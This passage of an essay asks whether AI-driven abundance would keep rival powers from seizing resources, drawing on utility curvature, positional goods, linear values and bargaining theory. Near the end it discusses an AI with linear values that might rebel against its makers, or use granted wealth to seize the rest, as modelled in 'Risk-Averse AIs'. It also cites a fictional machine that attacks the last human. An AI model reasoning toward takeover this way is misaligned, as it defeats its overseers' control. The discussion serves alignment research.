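All these studies compare richer people with poorer ones, so they cannot show that money caused the difference. Part of the benefit may come from being richer than other people, which growth shared by everyone would not provide. Happiness scores are also not the same as utility. They suggest a γ near 1 only if each point on the scale adds the same utility, and a scale that ends at 100 can't show whether utility has a ceiling.

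### How much risk more wealth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used γ to ask how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the growth AI might bring. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who cares about everyone's expected utility chooses how long to run the AI. With logarithmic utility, the planner runs it for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the total risk of extinction to one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

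In the second model, the risk of extinction comes only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and lifespans may also double. The table gives the largest chance of extinction the planner would accept. Jones did not report figures for a γ of 1.5, but they can be calculated with the same formula.

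| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, the planner would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in return for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 3, even infinite consumption does not justify a 3% risk of extinction.

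Jones models a planner who gambles with a technology and has no rival to attack, but the model bears on a weakness in Drexler's argument, which is that once the boom is over, rich powers need the same odds as poor ones to justify an attack. The risk of death changes this because the loss from dying, measured in consumption, grows as people get richer. Jones gives death a utility of zero and values a year of life in America today at six times a year's average consumption. With those values and γ at 2, a person with today's average consumption would accept about an 8% risk of death to double it permanently. Someone a thousand times richer would accept only about 1 in 14,000. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk falls much less, from about 10% to 5%.

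Existing wealth can make a power more cautious about trying to seize more, provided that extra wealth quickly loses value to its leaders and that they expect to die if the attempt fails. Leaders who expect to survive a defeat have much less reason to become more cautious as they get richer.

### If wealth can buy more years of life

The two right-hand columns of the table show how the result changes when people live longer. Someone who owns three televisions gains little from a fourth, but extra years give that person more time to enjoy everything else. Doubling the lifespan raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. If the planner also discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk exceeds 90% even when γ is 3.

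This concern is behind Bostrom's caveat in *Superintelligence* that returns may diminish less once resources can buy more time alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) illustrates how much time that could be. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. The paper's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. In this model, launching immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. The calculation considers only average lifespan, and Bostrom's later models also allow for extra years being worth less than earlier ones.

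Whether this undermines restraint depends on what the assured share can buy. If rejuvenation is cheap once someone has invented it, every power's share will cover it. Seizing more would then add no years to a leader's life, and leaders who expect to live another 1,400 years would have far more to lose than leaders who expect another 40.

The caveat matters if additional resources keep extending life. Suppose a leader values every year equally and can live 1,400 years on the assured share or 2,800 by owning everything. That leader would accept up to a 50% chance of dying while trying to take everything, just as someone with linear utility would.

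### Wealth beyond the reach of surveys

The evidence on happiness covers a narrow range of wealth. In the phone data, researchers treat everyone in the top bracket as earning $625,000, which is about 42 times $15,000, or between five and six doublings. A thousandfold expansion would add ten more doublings, and using the full output of the Sun would add more than forty. Surveys cannot show whether the curve keeps its shape over so many doublings.

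Surveys also reflect only what money can buy now. In 1900 no fortune could buy antibiotics, and a study of rich people's happiness that year could not have shown how much they would have valued them. A curve that looks flat today may steepen when technology provides better things to buy. Abundance and new goods would probably arrive together, since the same AI would produce both.

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) is more hopeful. It cites research that finds rich nations are often past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being. It then suggests that very advanced civilisations might see no reason to settle whole galaxies, which would help explain why we see no sign of them. This is highly speculative because it extends a curve measured in present-day humans to societies and machines that nobody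 has observed.

Some of the experiments Vallstrom cites use the ultimatum game, which is closer to the problem of rival powers. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Players refuse unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which is encouraging because it suggests that people are less willing to destroy a large prize over an unequal division. But in some of the same experiments, proposers also offered a smaller fraction when the sum was larger. Greater total wealth may therefore make the weaker power more willing to accept an unequal share, while also leading the stronger power to offer it a smaller one.

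### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires' incomes are already well above those in most surveys. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy. Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total, so at an assumed return of 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion annually without touching their capital. Their giving is roughly 6% of that return.

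Moorhouse and MacAskill were testing the idea that people who have satisfied their own wants will spend most of any further wealth on helping others. They conclude that the figure weakly suggests they won't. Their caution seems right, because the 5% is notional and one year's giving does not show what billionaires will leave to charity when they die. Much of a founder's fortune may also be shares in their own company, so giving it away would mean giving up control.

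The figure is even weaker evidence about restraint. A billionaire who gives nothing away may still be unwilling to bet the whole fortune on a chance of doubling it, and the argument from abundance depends only on that unwillingness. Still, people can hardly be spending the other 94% on personal comforts. If they keep it for the sake of control, rank or some project without a natural limit, a larger share may not satisfy them.

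### Governments, companies and movements

Almost all this evidence concerns individuals, whereas the powers in the argument would be states or companies. A president's standard of living barely changes when the country's territory doubles, so a president who is content with a comfortable life may still want more territory. Leaders often pursue aims that will outlast them, such as national security, a company's market position or the spread of a faith. None of the happiness surveys measured how quickly such aims reach diminishing returns.

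The easiest case is a government that cares only about its citizens' consumption. If it divided resources equally among a fixed population, its utility function would have the same γ as theirs. Jones's planner works this way, and population size drops out of the calculation. If the government instead used new resources to support more people at the same standard of living, and counted each additional life as equally valuable, twice the resources would be twice as good, with no diminishing returns.

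Companies may be less cautious than the people who own them. An investor with shares in hundreds of firms loses little when one fails, so has reason to want each firm to take any gamble that makes money on average, which amounts to linear utility. Managers whose careers depend on a single firm usually prefer more safety. If a company led the field in AI, how willing it was to attempt a power grab would depend partly on whether investors or managers controlled it. A founder with a majority of the votes might share neither group's attitude.

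For states, the closest evidence is how they have behaved as they grew richer. But whether states go to war depends on fear and military strength as well as on how much more they want, so even a long peace between two rich states would not show that either had as much as it wanted.

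## Status, power and other goods whose supply cannot grow

A power that wanted only comfort for its citizens would lose interest in further resources fairly soon. If it also wanted to be ahead of its rivals, it might never lose interest, because even a thousandfold expansion, shared equally, would leave the ranking of powers unchanged.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He expected living standards in "progressive countries" to rise four- to eightfold within a century, enough to meet the absolute needs. But he thought the desire for superiority "may indeed be insatiable", because it rises with the general level. This did not worry him much, since he also expected people to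 stop admiring the pursuit of wealth once society no longer depended on it. His forecast assumed that there would be no important wars, so peace was a condition of abundance for him, whereas in the argument from abundance it is a result.

### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch gave relative needs their modern name, positional goods, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A positional good is one whose worth depends on having more of it than others, such as rank or dominance. Hirsch's own category was wider. It included anything that crowding spoils and anything "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", a definition Donald Hirsch quotes from the book in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*. People want some of these goods because few other people have them (Claassen, 2009), while other goods, such as an empty road, get worse as more people use them. In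 *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, Lee (2016) points out that every American family might own a car, but they can't all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard.

Hirsch believed that growth makes positional goods more important, because people who have enough of everything else join the competition for them. In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he counted leadership positions among the things that no amount of growth can provide for everyone who wants them.

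Lee finds Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy, with good reason. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can protect their self-esteem by disagreeing about which accomplishments matter. The best chess player in a town and its best cook can both feel that they have come first. People can easily invent new rankings, so the number of first places is not quite fixed. This only works if people can choose which rankings to care about.

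### How much people care about being ahead

Most research on the subject copies a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, *Is More Always Better?* They asked 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health whether they would rather earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half preferred the $50,000, giving up half their real income to earn more than others.

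The answers varied a lot between goods. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the main results. In 1998 attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and holiday time was the least. In a 2005 follow-up, health and safety were among the least positional, and respondents cared more about being ahead in public goods than in private ones. These results are mixed evidence on whether abundance would make rival powers hold back. Longer and safer lives are among the main benefits AI might bring, and people seem fairly content to share those equally. But governments deal largely in public goods, where respondents cared more about being ahead.

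The Harvard sample was small and unusual. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany and allowed them to say that they had no preference. Respondents could choose an income of 3,000 euros a month while others received 2,000, or 4,000 while others received 6,000. Just under 33% chose the 3,000, which was the positional answer. The share of positional answers was 25% for working hours and 16% for debt. Positional answers outnumbered the opposite ones only for a child's intelligence, where more people wanted a child with an IQ of 100 among children averaging 90 than a child with 110 among children averaging 120. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose the lower income and higher rank, even after the researchers controlled for satisfaction with income, work ethic and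 views on growth and the environment. The income question therefore probably measures a concern with rank.

A rough calculation turns these choices into weights. Suppose a person gives weight 1 − β to the logarithm of their own income, and weight β to the logarithm of the ratio between their income and everyone else's. This simplifies to

u = ln(own income) − β · ln(others' income)

In the Harvard question, such a person takes the lower income if β is above one third (ln 2 ÷ ln 8). In the German question, the threshold is about 0.26 (ln(4/3) ÷ ln 3). On this reading, roughly half of the American respondents and a third of the German ones gave rank at least that much weight. These estimates are uncertain because the respondents were giving up only hypothetical money.

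Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, rejects the view that people mainly want to feel superior to others. Migration seems to support him. Millions of people have left poor countries for rich ones where they start near the bottom, and very few have gone the other way to be near the top. But migrants may still compare themselves with the people they left behind, and people with a modest β could also want a great deal more money.

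What people choose also depends on whether others are free to compete with them. Obst (2025), in *Keeping Up by Working More*, asked German university students to decide for an imaginary future relative who earned 26,000 euros a year for a 35-hour week. The relative could either earn 4,000 euros more or work five hours less. When half of the relative's colleagues were taking the money and half the time off, 47% of students chose the money. When the decision applied to the relative and all the colleagues together, so that nobody could get ahead or fall behind, 36% did. Some of the students would therefore compete if they had to but would rather that nobody did. Rivals with similar preferences might welcome a joint commitment to restraint but still compete without one.

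### What stays scarce when machines do the work

Economists have begun to ask which goods will remain scarce if AI and robots can produce nearly everything else. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagine quadrillionaires bidding up the price of the world's most beautiful beach. Natural resources now account for only about 5% of world income, and there are few signs that this share is rising. It would presumably approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the planet, but Trammell and Patel think it may stay low for a long time. A shortage of land or minerals therefore need not be a large source of conflict when abundance first arrives.

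A country's rank may matter more, because full automation could freeze it. Poor countries now catch up by importing machines and methods for workers they already have. Once machines can replace the workers, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. They advise investors who want a large share of the future, not just a large budget, to take unusual risks while they are behind. Most will go bust, but they have no other hope of catching up. A government that was losing the race to build AI and cared about its place in the world could reason the same way and decide to act before the ranking became fixed.

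In June 2026, Patel discussed scarcity again with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Imas expects lasting scarcity in work that people value partly because a human does it. In one of his experiments, participants bid real money for an art print. When they believed that only one copy existed, they offered much more for a print by a person than for one by an AI. Believing that there were 500 copies greatly lowered their bids for the human's print but didn't change their bids for the AI's, so exclusiveness alone can't explain the result. Imas thinks buyers of the single human print felt a connection with the artist.

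Trammell doubts that such goods will come to dominate spending. He said a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that rich people would have all the yurts, yogurt and horses they could use and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still take a negligible share of spending.

Whoever is right, two rich powers would have little reason to fight over singers or painters, since each has its own. Drexler's later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that more and more of what people value is information, which one power can use without leaving less for another. Influence is more worrying. Trammell noted that people who want their politics, philosophy or religion to prevail can end up in an "arms race over what society looks like". If both sides spend a thousand times as much on persuasion, neither gets any closer to winning.

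### The odds a rank-seeking power would need

The same division of weights can be applied to a power deciding whether to attempt a grab. Let β now be the weight it gives to its share of the total and 1 − β the weight it gives to its living standard, which runs from 0 to 1:

u = (1 − β) · living standard + β · share

Abundance has already raised the living standard to its maximum of 1. A power that holds half the total therefore has a utility of 1 − β/2, and owning everything would give it 1. If a failed grab would leave it with nothing at all, its utility would fall to 0, and the break-even probability of winning is

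p* = 1 − β/2

The required chance of winning is 90% if β is 0.2 and 70% if β is 0.6. Even a power that cares mostly about rank needs good odds, because defeat would also end its comfortable life.

Now suppose the winner would leave the loser comfortable, with the highest living standard but practically no share of the total. A loser's utility is then 1 − β, and

p* = [(1 − β/2) − (1 − β)] ÷ [1 − (1 − β)] = (β/2) ÷ β = 50%

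β has dropped out. With its living standard safe whatever happens, the power has only its rank at stake, so one that cares slightly about rank needs the same odds as one that cares about nothing else. Only if β is exactly zero does the power have no reason to fight, or to avoid fighting.

A generous floor for losers thus also makes a grab less frightening, because defeat is less terrible. Drexler's essay answers the problem of status by pointing out that very unequal wealth could become compatible with a high standard of living for everyone. This is a good reply to someone who fears poverty. But in the model, that high standard of living is the comfortable floor, which lowers the break-even probability from 90% to 50%.

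The effect is much weaker if a power even modestly doubts that the winner would be generous. The table gives break-even probabilities for a power that holds half the total and would be left either comfortable or ruined after a defeat.

| Weight on share (β) | Certain ruin | 50% chance of comfort | 90% chance of comfort | Certain comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 95% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 83% | 64% | 50% |
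| 0.6 | 70% | 63% | 53% | 50% |

A power with a β of 0.05 that was 90% sure of good treatment would still want better than four-to-one odds.

A power with a small β also has little to gain by winning. If the loser is sure of a comfortable life, the difference between victory and defeat is β, and an attempt that sets the power back by c, win or lose, has a break-even probability of 1/2 + c/β. Suppose c is 0.01, a hundredth of the difference in value between ruin and owning everything. The power then needs a 55% chance of winning to break even if β is 0.2, and a 100% chance if β is 0.02. Deaths, disgrace at home and danger to the leaders could easily add up to a loss that large. So the floor is risky mainly when a power cares a fair amount about rank and its leaders expect to come through a defeat unharmed.

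A war that would destroy half of all wealth deters two equal powers that simply want more wealth, but it might not deter a power that wants a larger share. The winner would own 100% of what was left, and after a thousandfold expansion, half the total would still be plenty to live on.

Powers with different shares need different odds to justify a gamble. With a comfortable floor, the break-even probability equals the share a power already holds, so a power with a tenth of the total would gamble on any chance above one in ten of taking everything. Without the floor, and with β at 0.2, it would need an 82% chance. The floor therefore increases willingness to gamble most among the powers with the least, which are also the ones it is meant to reassure.

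In the model, the value of an equal share is halfway between that of first place and last, which may be wrong. Some governments may hate being below a rival much more than they would enjoy being above one. A government as satisfied with an equal share as with first place would never attack to gain rank unless it was certain to win. If a government cared only about outright first place and defeat was comfortable, any chance of winning would be worth taking.

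### Rank among states

None of the surveys asked governments what they want, but historical evidence suggests that states fight over status. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon estimated each state's status from the pattern of diplomats other states sent it, then compared that with the status it would expect given its power. States with less status than expected were more likely to start wars and smaller armed disputes, especially if they fell short relative to a group of close peers. Both starting a conflict and winning one tended to raise a state's status over the following five and ten years.

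Embassies are a crude measure of esteem. A state with more power than standing is often a rising one, which may have other reasons to fight, so the first finding does not prove that wounded pride causes wars. The second finding is a bigger problem for the argument from abundance. If victory itself brings status, a state can want a war without wanting anything its enemy owns, and cheap energy or asteroid metals would not remove that motive.

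Political scientists had already argued for years about a related problem, whether states judge an agreement by what they gain or by how their gain compares with their partner's. Joseph Grieco (1988) proposed that a state's utility is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds a gap in the partner's favour. Grieco thought k was always above zero, because today's partner might be tomorrow's enemy.

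In Drexler's thousandfold expansion with a 90% share for one side, the poorer side still gains 200-fold. If payoffs are simply amounts of resources, the formula implies that the poorer side would turn down that gain and keep what it has today for any k above about one eighth. A larger expansion barely raises that threshold, because the gap between the two sides grows in proportion.

Duncan Snidal (1991) accepted that such concerns can wreck cooperation between two states, but showed that they matter much less when there are more states, because two that make a deal both pull ahead of those left out. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others. If there is only one other state, it refuses any deal that gives that state more. If there are four others and it makes a deal with one of them, the other three gain nothing, so it comes out ahead unless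 its partner gains more than four times as much.

Snidal's result is encouraging if many powers share the lead in AI, but much less so if only two do. It is also easier to apply to a trade deal than to a universal promise of restraint, which would leave its members no outsiders to pull ahead of.

Robert Powell (1991) traced the problem to how much states lose by fighting. The states in his model want only absolute gains, but if they would lose little in a war, one that gains more can use its advantage to attack one that gained less. They can accept unequal deals when war would be damaging enough. On this account, strong defences of the sort Drexler hopes for would make large inequalities tolerable to states that want power only for safety, but not to states that value rank for its own sake.

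Nozick's point that there are many ways to gain status offers such a state some hope. Countries take pride in different things, including long lives, great universities and football, and Renshon's results suggest that they compare themselves mainly with a few peers. What people admire can also change, as Keynes hoped it would with wealth. Around 1900 European governments prized colonies partly for prestige, but a government that set out to acquire colonies today would mostly earn contempt. If seizing a star system early came to look equally disgraceful, the desire for status would favour restraint.

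This reply works less well for power over others, because a country can ignore a ranking in which it does badly but not a rival that can give it orders. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* links the desire for such power, which Drexler admits remains a problem, to worries about security between unequal powers. One side can command only if another obeys, so growth cannot give every power authority over the rest. Machines could supply each leader with any number of obedient servants, which might satisfy someone who just likes having orders carried out, but would not satisfy someone who wants people with aims of their own to give way.

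## Values that always want more resources

Some powers might want ever more resources even without rivals to stay ahead of. A government that thought every additional happy life made the world better by the same amount would have linear values, meaning it would value its millionth star system as much as its first.

Linear values need not be generous. A church might want a congregation around every star, and a political movement might want every inhabited world to live by its principles. Moorhouse and MacAskill add purely selfish cases. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies just to own them, or want more and more shrines to their own image.

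Resource-satiable values, by contrast, can be almost fully met with a small, finite amount of resources. A single number can determine which kind of values an AI has. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk that presents work mostly by Shulman, Salamon imagines an AI that wants copies of a certain genome, up to some number n. If a trillionth of the universe has room for n copies, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything. If n copies would fill the universe, it prefers the 10% chance, which yields a hundred billion times as many copies on average.

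### How each kind of power treats a gamble

A utility function is concave if each additional unit of resources adds less utility than the last, linear if it adds the same amount, and convex if it adds more. Suppose a power can have half of all resources for certain or an even chance of getting all or nothing. It will take the half if its utility function is concave, gamble if it is convex, and be indifferent if it is linear.

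*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of convex values. An agent might believe that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is the total amount of matter, half of it would be worth M²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting all of it would be worth M²/2 on average. The agent would give up a guaranteed half for any chance above one in four of getting everything.

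The table shows the chance of winning a power needs before it will give up a guaranteed half of the resources to try for all of them, assuming the loser gets nothing.

| Utility | No destruction | Fight destroys a fifth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Concave (√x) | 71% | 79% |
| Linear (x) | 50% | 62.5% |
| Convex (x²) | 25% | 39% |

Convex values can be much more extreme than this. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) describes a fictional machine whose utility doubles with every unit of resources it gains. It owns everything except one townhouse, where the last human has a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. A raid on the house would succeed about once in 80 billion attempts. The machine attacks anyway because the space inside would double its utility 300 billion times, and 37 doublings would have been enough to justify the raid.

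No guaranteed share of resources could restrain a machine like that, but the machine probably wouldn't survive long enough to become a great power. As one reader replied to Yass, an agent that keeps staking everything it has will almost certainly lose it all. Tomasik also thinks convex agents are rare. Linear powers are a more realistic worry, because they have no particular preference for ruinous bets and could accumulate resources for a long time.

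Someone with linear values may still be averse to risk. In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?*, Pettigrew considers someone for whom every unit of some good adds the same utility. Most people would say this person may reasonably prefer 30 units for certain to a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. Expected utility theory forbids that choice, but some rival theories permit it. A government could therefore want as many happy lives as possible and still refuse to risk them all in a war. Its restraint would come from its aversion to risk, and more resources would not strengthen that restraint.

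### How wealth can turn a satisfied power into a linear one

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that wealth could make linear values common, though such values seem unusual today. Most people have several wants, and they spend each dollar where they value the result most. They first buy food, shelter and comfort, but further spending on these soon matters less, so they move to wants where extra spending loses value more slowly. Someone with even a weak linear want will spend almost all their money on it if they become rich enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this want may be selfish or ideological rather than altruistic.

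Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses a utility function that makes the shift easy to calculate. Without a term for shared goods, it is

u = √x + 0.025y

where x is the number of dollars a person spends on basic comforts, and y is the number spent on simulations of that person. The next dollar of comforts adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400. The person therefore spends the first $400 on comforts and everything else on simulations. Comforts take up 4% of a $10,000 budget but only 0.004% of a $10 million one.

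The same function shows what happens to the person's caution. Suppose they can either keep what they have or risk all of it for a chance to double it.

| Wealth at stake | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|
| $100 | 71% |
| $400 | 67% |
| $10,000 | 51% |
| $10 million | 50.001% |

Getting richer makes this person bolder, but the argument from abundance depends on the opposite. They are cautious only about their basic comforts, which become a negligible part of what they could lose as their wealth grows. A power with similar preferences might be quite careful while poor and then gamble like a linear maximiser once everyone was rich.

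It is unclear whether real people would change in this way. Forethought notes that people now seem to spend fairly fixed fractions of their money on themselves and on good causes. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar, they rarely move much of their budget to it. If they kept to fixed fractions at every level of wealth, no single want would come to dominate their spending. The modest giving of billionaires fits this pattern, but it also fits a linear want unrelated to charity.

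In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman goes further and argues that AIs with very different goals would, with few exceptions, be averse to risking their resources. Salamon's talk explains why this might hold even for an AI that wants far more copies of its genome than the universe could contain. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that unknown physics would make room for 10²⁰⁰ copies. That chance outweighs everything the AI could do with ordinary stars, so it cares mainly about running physics experiments. Owning ten times as much of the universe would not make it ten times as good at physics, so it would prefer guaranteed resources for a decent laboratory to a gamble for all the stars.

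This argument is ingenious, but it offers weak support for peace. It works only if linear powers base all their decisions on tiny probabilities, which would be a strange way for a government to reason. If the new physics were discovered, the powers would also have vastly more to fight over.

Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is altruistic, about one linear actor in a hundred would be. The proportion is higher among linear actors because people who now have ambitions on a cosmic scale tend to be altruists. But wealth, and long reflection with AI advisers, could give linear values to many other kinds of people, which keeps the proportion from being higher still. If all altruists have linear values, the guess implies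 that about a tenth of the whole population does.

The number matters a great deal for how good the future would be, but much less for whether rivals would hold back. A power that wants to create as many happy people as possible has as much use for its neighbour's stars as one that wants to build as many shrines as possible.

### Dividing space by location

Satiable and linear powers can make excellent trading partners. *Moral trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges between people with different moral views that leave both sides thinking the world is better. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people want a utopia of a fairly familiar kind, while a smaller group of utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians.

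The Milky Way has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars, and even the lower estimate of the number of stars within reach is 10¹⁸. The utilitarians would therefore give up less than one part in two million of what they wanted by leaving the Milky Way to the majority, which would give up galaxies it had little use for. Both would get nearly everything they could hope for, even if one side had started out much weaker.

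They can also make deals under uncertainty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a deal in which a more linear party insures a more cautious one. The cautious party receives a guaranteed minimum if the resources of space never come up for sale, and hands over part of its gains if they do. The cautious party avoids the outcome it fears, and the linear party owns more on average.

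After such a division, the linear side would be more than two million times richer than its neighbour. To a linear power, the Milky Way would be worth only a tiny fraction of what it already had, so if defences made an attacker lose even a millionth of its holdings, conquest would leave it worse off. The weaker side would still need to be able to inflict that much damage on a far stronger opponent.

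A bigger difficulty is that dividing space this way would not allow time for a long reflection. The utilitarians would want to launch their probes at once, because a late start means fewer happy lives, so the majority would have to make a delay a condition of the deal. The utilitarians would probably agree, because the majority would be giving up claims that they valued far more than it did.

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide space is before the first probes leave. The parties could each take a region, or agree on a mixed cargo that serves all their values and send it everywhere. With a mixed cargo, nobody could gain by settling more than their share. Either plan assumes that the probes and their successors will keep the same aims for billions of years, which Tomasik considers very hard to guarantee. Inspectors would not help much over intergalactic distances. Gathering representatives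 from across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and sending back the results would take about 110 million years.

### Why two linear powers have less to trade

Unlike a satiable power, a linear power always wants more stars, however many it has. If two linear powers have the same use for every star, then whenever one gains a star, the other loses just as much as the first gains.

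Factions that always want more resources can still trade if they value different ones. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants planets for their metal and another that wants stars for their energy. Suppose each owns half of the planets and half of the stars, and its favourite kind provides 90% of the value it would get from owning everything. If they swap so that each owns all of its favourite kind, each goes from 50% to 90% of that value.

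Sometimes the same resources can serve two sets of values at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Let h be the fraction of each side's ideal that such a compromise achieves. If two equal powers devote everything to the compromise, each gets h instead of the one half it would get by keeping its resources separate, so both gain whenever h is above one half.

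Tomasik gives a case in which h is about 0.6. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. The two groups are racing to control the first advanced AI, with even odds of winning, so each can expect 50 points out of 100. Instead, they could agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, such as many insects, and keep some examples of everything. Each side might then be guaranteed 60 points.

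Both sides in this example have diminishing returns, because they can satisfy their most important concerns first. With linear powers, h is likely to be much lower. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the most efficient way to produce value on one linear view to be very specific, and nearly useless on another. A machine that produces the most pleasure per watt may have no capacity left for wisdom, and a linear power will be reluctant to give up even one watt.

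Similar values do not necessarily make it easier to strike a bargain. Two people who care most about worship but worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Even a perfect compromise between two equal powers can at most double what each gets. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal for a hundred different sets of values, which probably doesn't exist.

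### A shared good that everyone values a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* proposes another kind of bargain, which works best when values are linear. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each most wants to fill it with simulations of themselves and doesn't care about anyone else's. But they all also value some shared good, such as civilisations of happy people, a thousandth as much as their own simulations.

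If everyone acts alone, each person fills one galaxy with simulations and gets a value of 1. If they all devote their galaxies to the shared good, each gets

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, although nobody has become less selfish. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, called things like this moral public goods. Many people want them to exist for moral reasons, and all of them benefit whether or not they contributed.

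Pooling benefits participants only if their number, multiplied by the weight each gives to the shared good relative to private aims, is above 1. In the example, this takes more than a thousand people. Ten rival powers would each have to value the shared good more than a tenth as much as their private aims, and two powers more than half as much. Pooling therefore suits the millions of citizens within each power much better than it suits a handful of rival governments.

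Abundance could even make the rivalry worse. Forethought considers a nationalist who cares a hundred times as much about benefits to the nation as about the good everyone shares. Such a nationalist does better by pooling resources with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people on Earth. Their government would then have an enormous budget for a national project, and might want more without limit.

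Participants would also be tempted to cheat, since one who secretly kept one galaxy for simulations would gain 1 and lose only 0.001. A contract that required everyone's signature would fail if one person refused, while requiring only 90% would tempt people to let others contribute instead. With advanced technology, people could even avoid being asked to contribute by changing their own values so that they no longer cared about the shared good.

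Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best method anyone has found so far. This is a difficulty for voluntary restraint among rival powers, because taxing them would require an authority above them. Ten governments could sign a unanimous contract more easily than a million people could, but ten participants gain far less from pooling resources than a million do.

Another of Forethought's suggestions, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, needs no authority. An agent assumes that the universe, or a wider multiverse, contains vast numbers of others who reason as it does. Choosing the shared good is then evidence that they will choose it too, so the agent cannot expect them to contribute if it does not. This might persuade even a lone dictator, but only one who accepted a controversial theory of rational choice and believed that those distant counterparts existed.

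The proposal also depends on people responding to a better bargain. If they kept spending fixed fractions of their wealth on private and shared goods, as they seem to do now, pooling would not change how much they gave.

### Settling without being satisfied

Two linear powers with nothing to trade can still prefer a settlement, because a fight would destroy some of what they both want.

In the example of two equal powers facing thousandfold growth, suppose each has an even chance of winning, a fight would destroy a fifth of the total, and the loser would keep only what it has today. A linear power can expect about 40% of the total from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. The bargaining range, the set of divisions both sides prefer to fighting, therefore runs from 40–60 to 60–40, and an equal split is well inside it.

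If the total became a thousand times larger, each power with logarithmic utility would accept as little as 2% of it, so almost any division would be better than a fight. If the total became a million times larger, a logarithmic power would accept less than a tenth of 1%, but a linear power would still demand 40%.

Linear powers therefore have to rely on the destructiveness of war to give them room to bargain. If a fight would destroy only 1% of the total, their bargaining range shrinks to between 49.5% and 50.5%, and a slight disagreement about who would win could eliminate it. The logarithmic powers' range would hardly change, so abundance would still give them a wide margin for error.

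*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) makes a similar comparison for an AI system that might rebel against its makers. If the AI has linear values and a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its makers would have to offer it more than half the universe to get it to cooperate. A sufficiently cautious AI might cooperate for about ten cents a day. The AI with linear values might also doubt that anyone would hand over so much, and if they did, it could use its new wealth to seize the rest. Rival states would have the same worries about a neighbour with linear values.

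### Threats between value systems

If a power cares about what happens everywhere, its rivals can threaten to hurt it without touching its territory, by producing something it hates.

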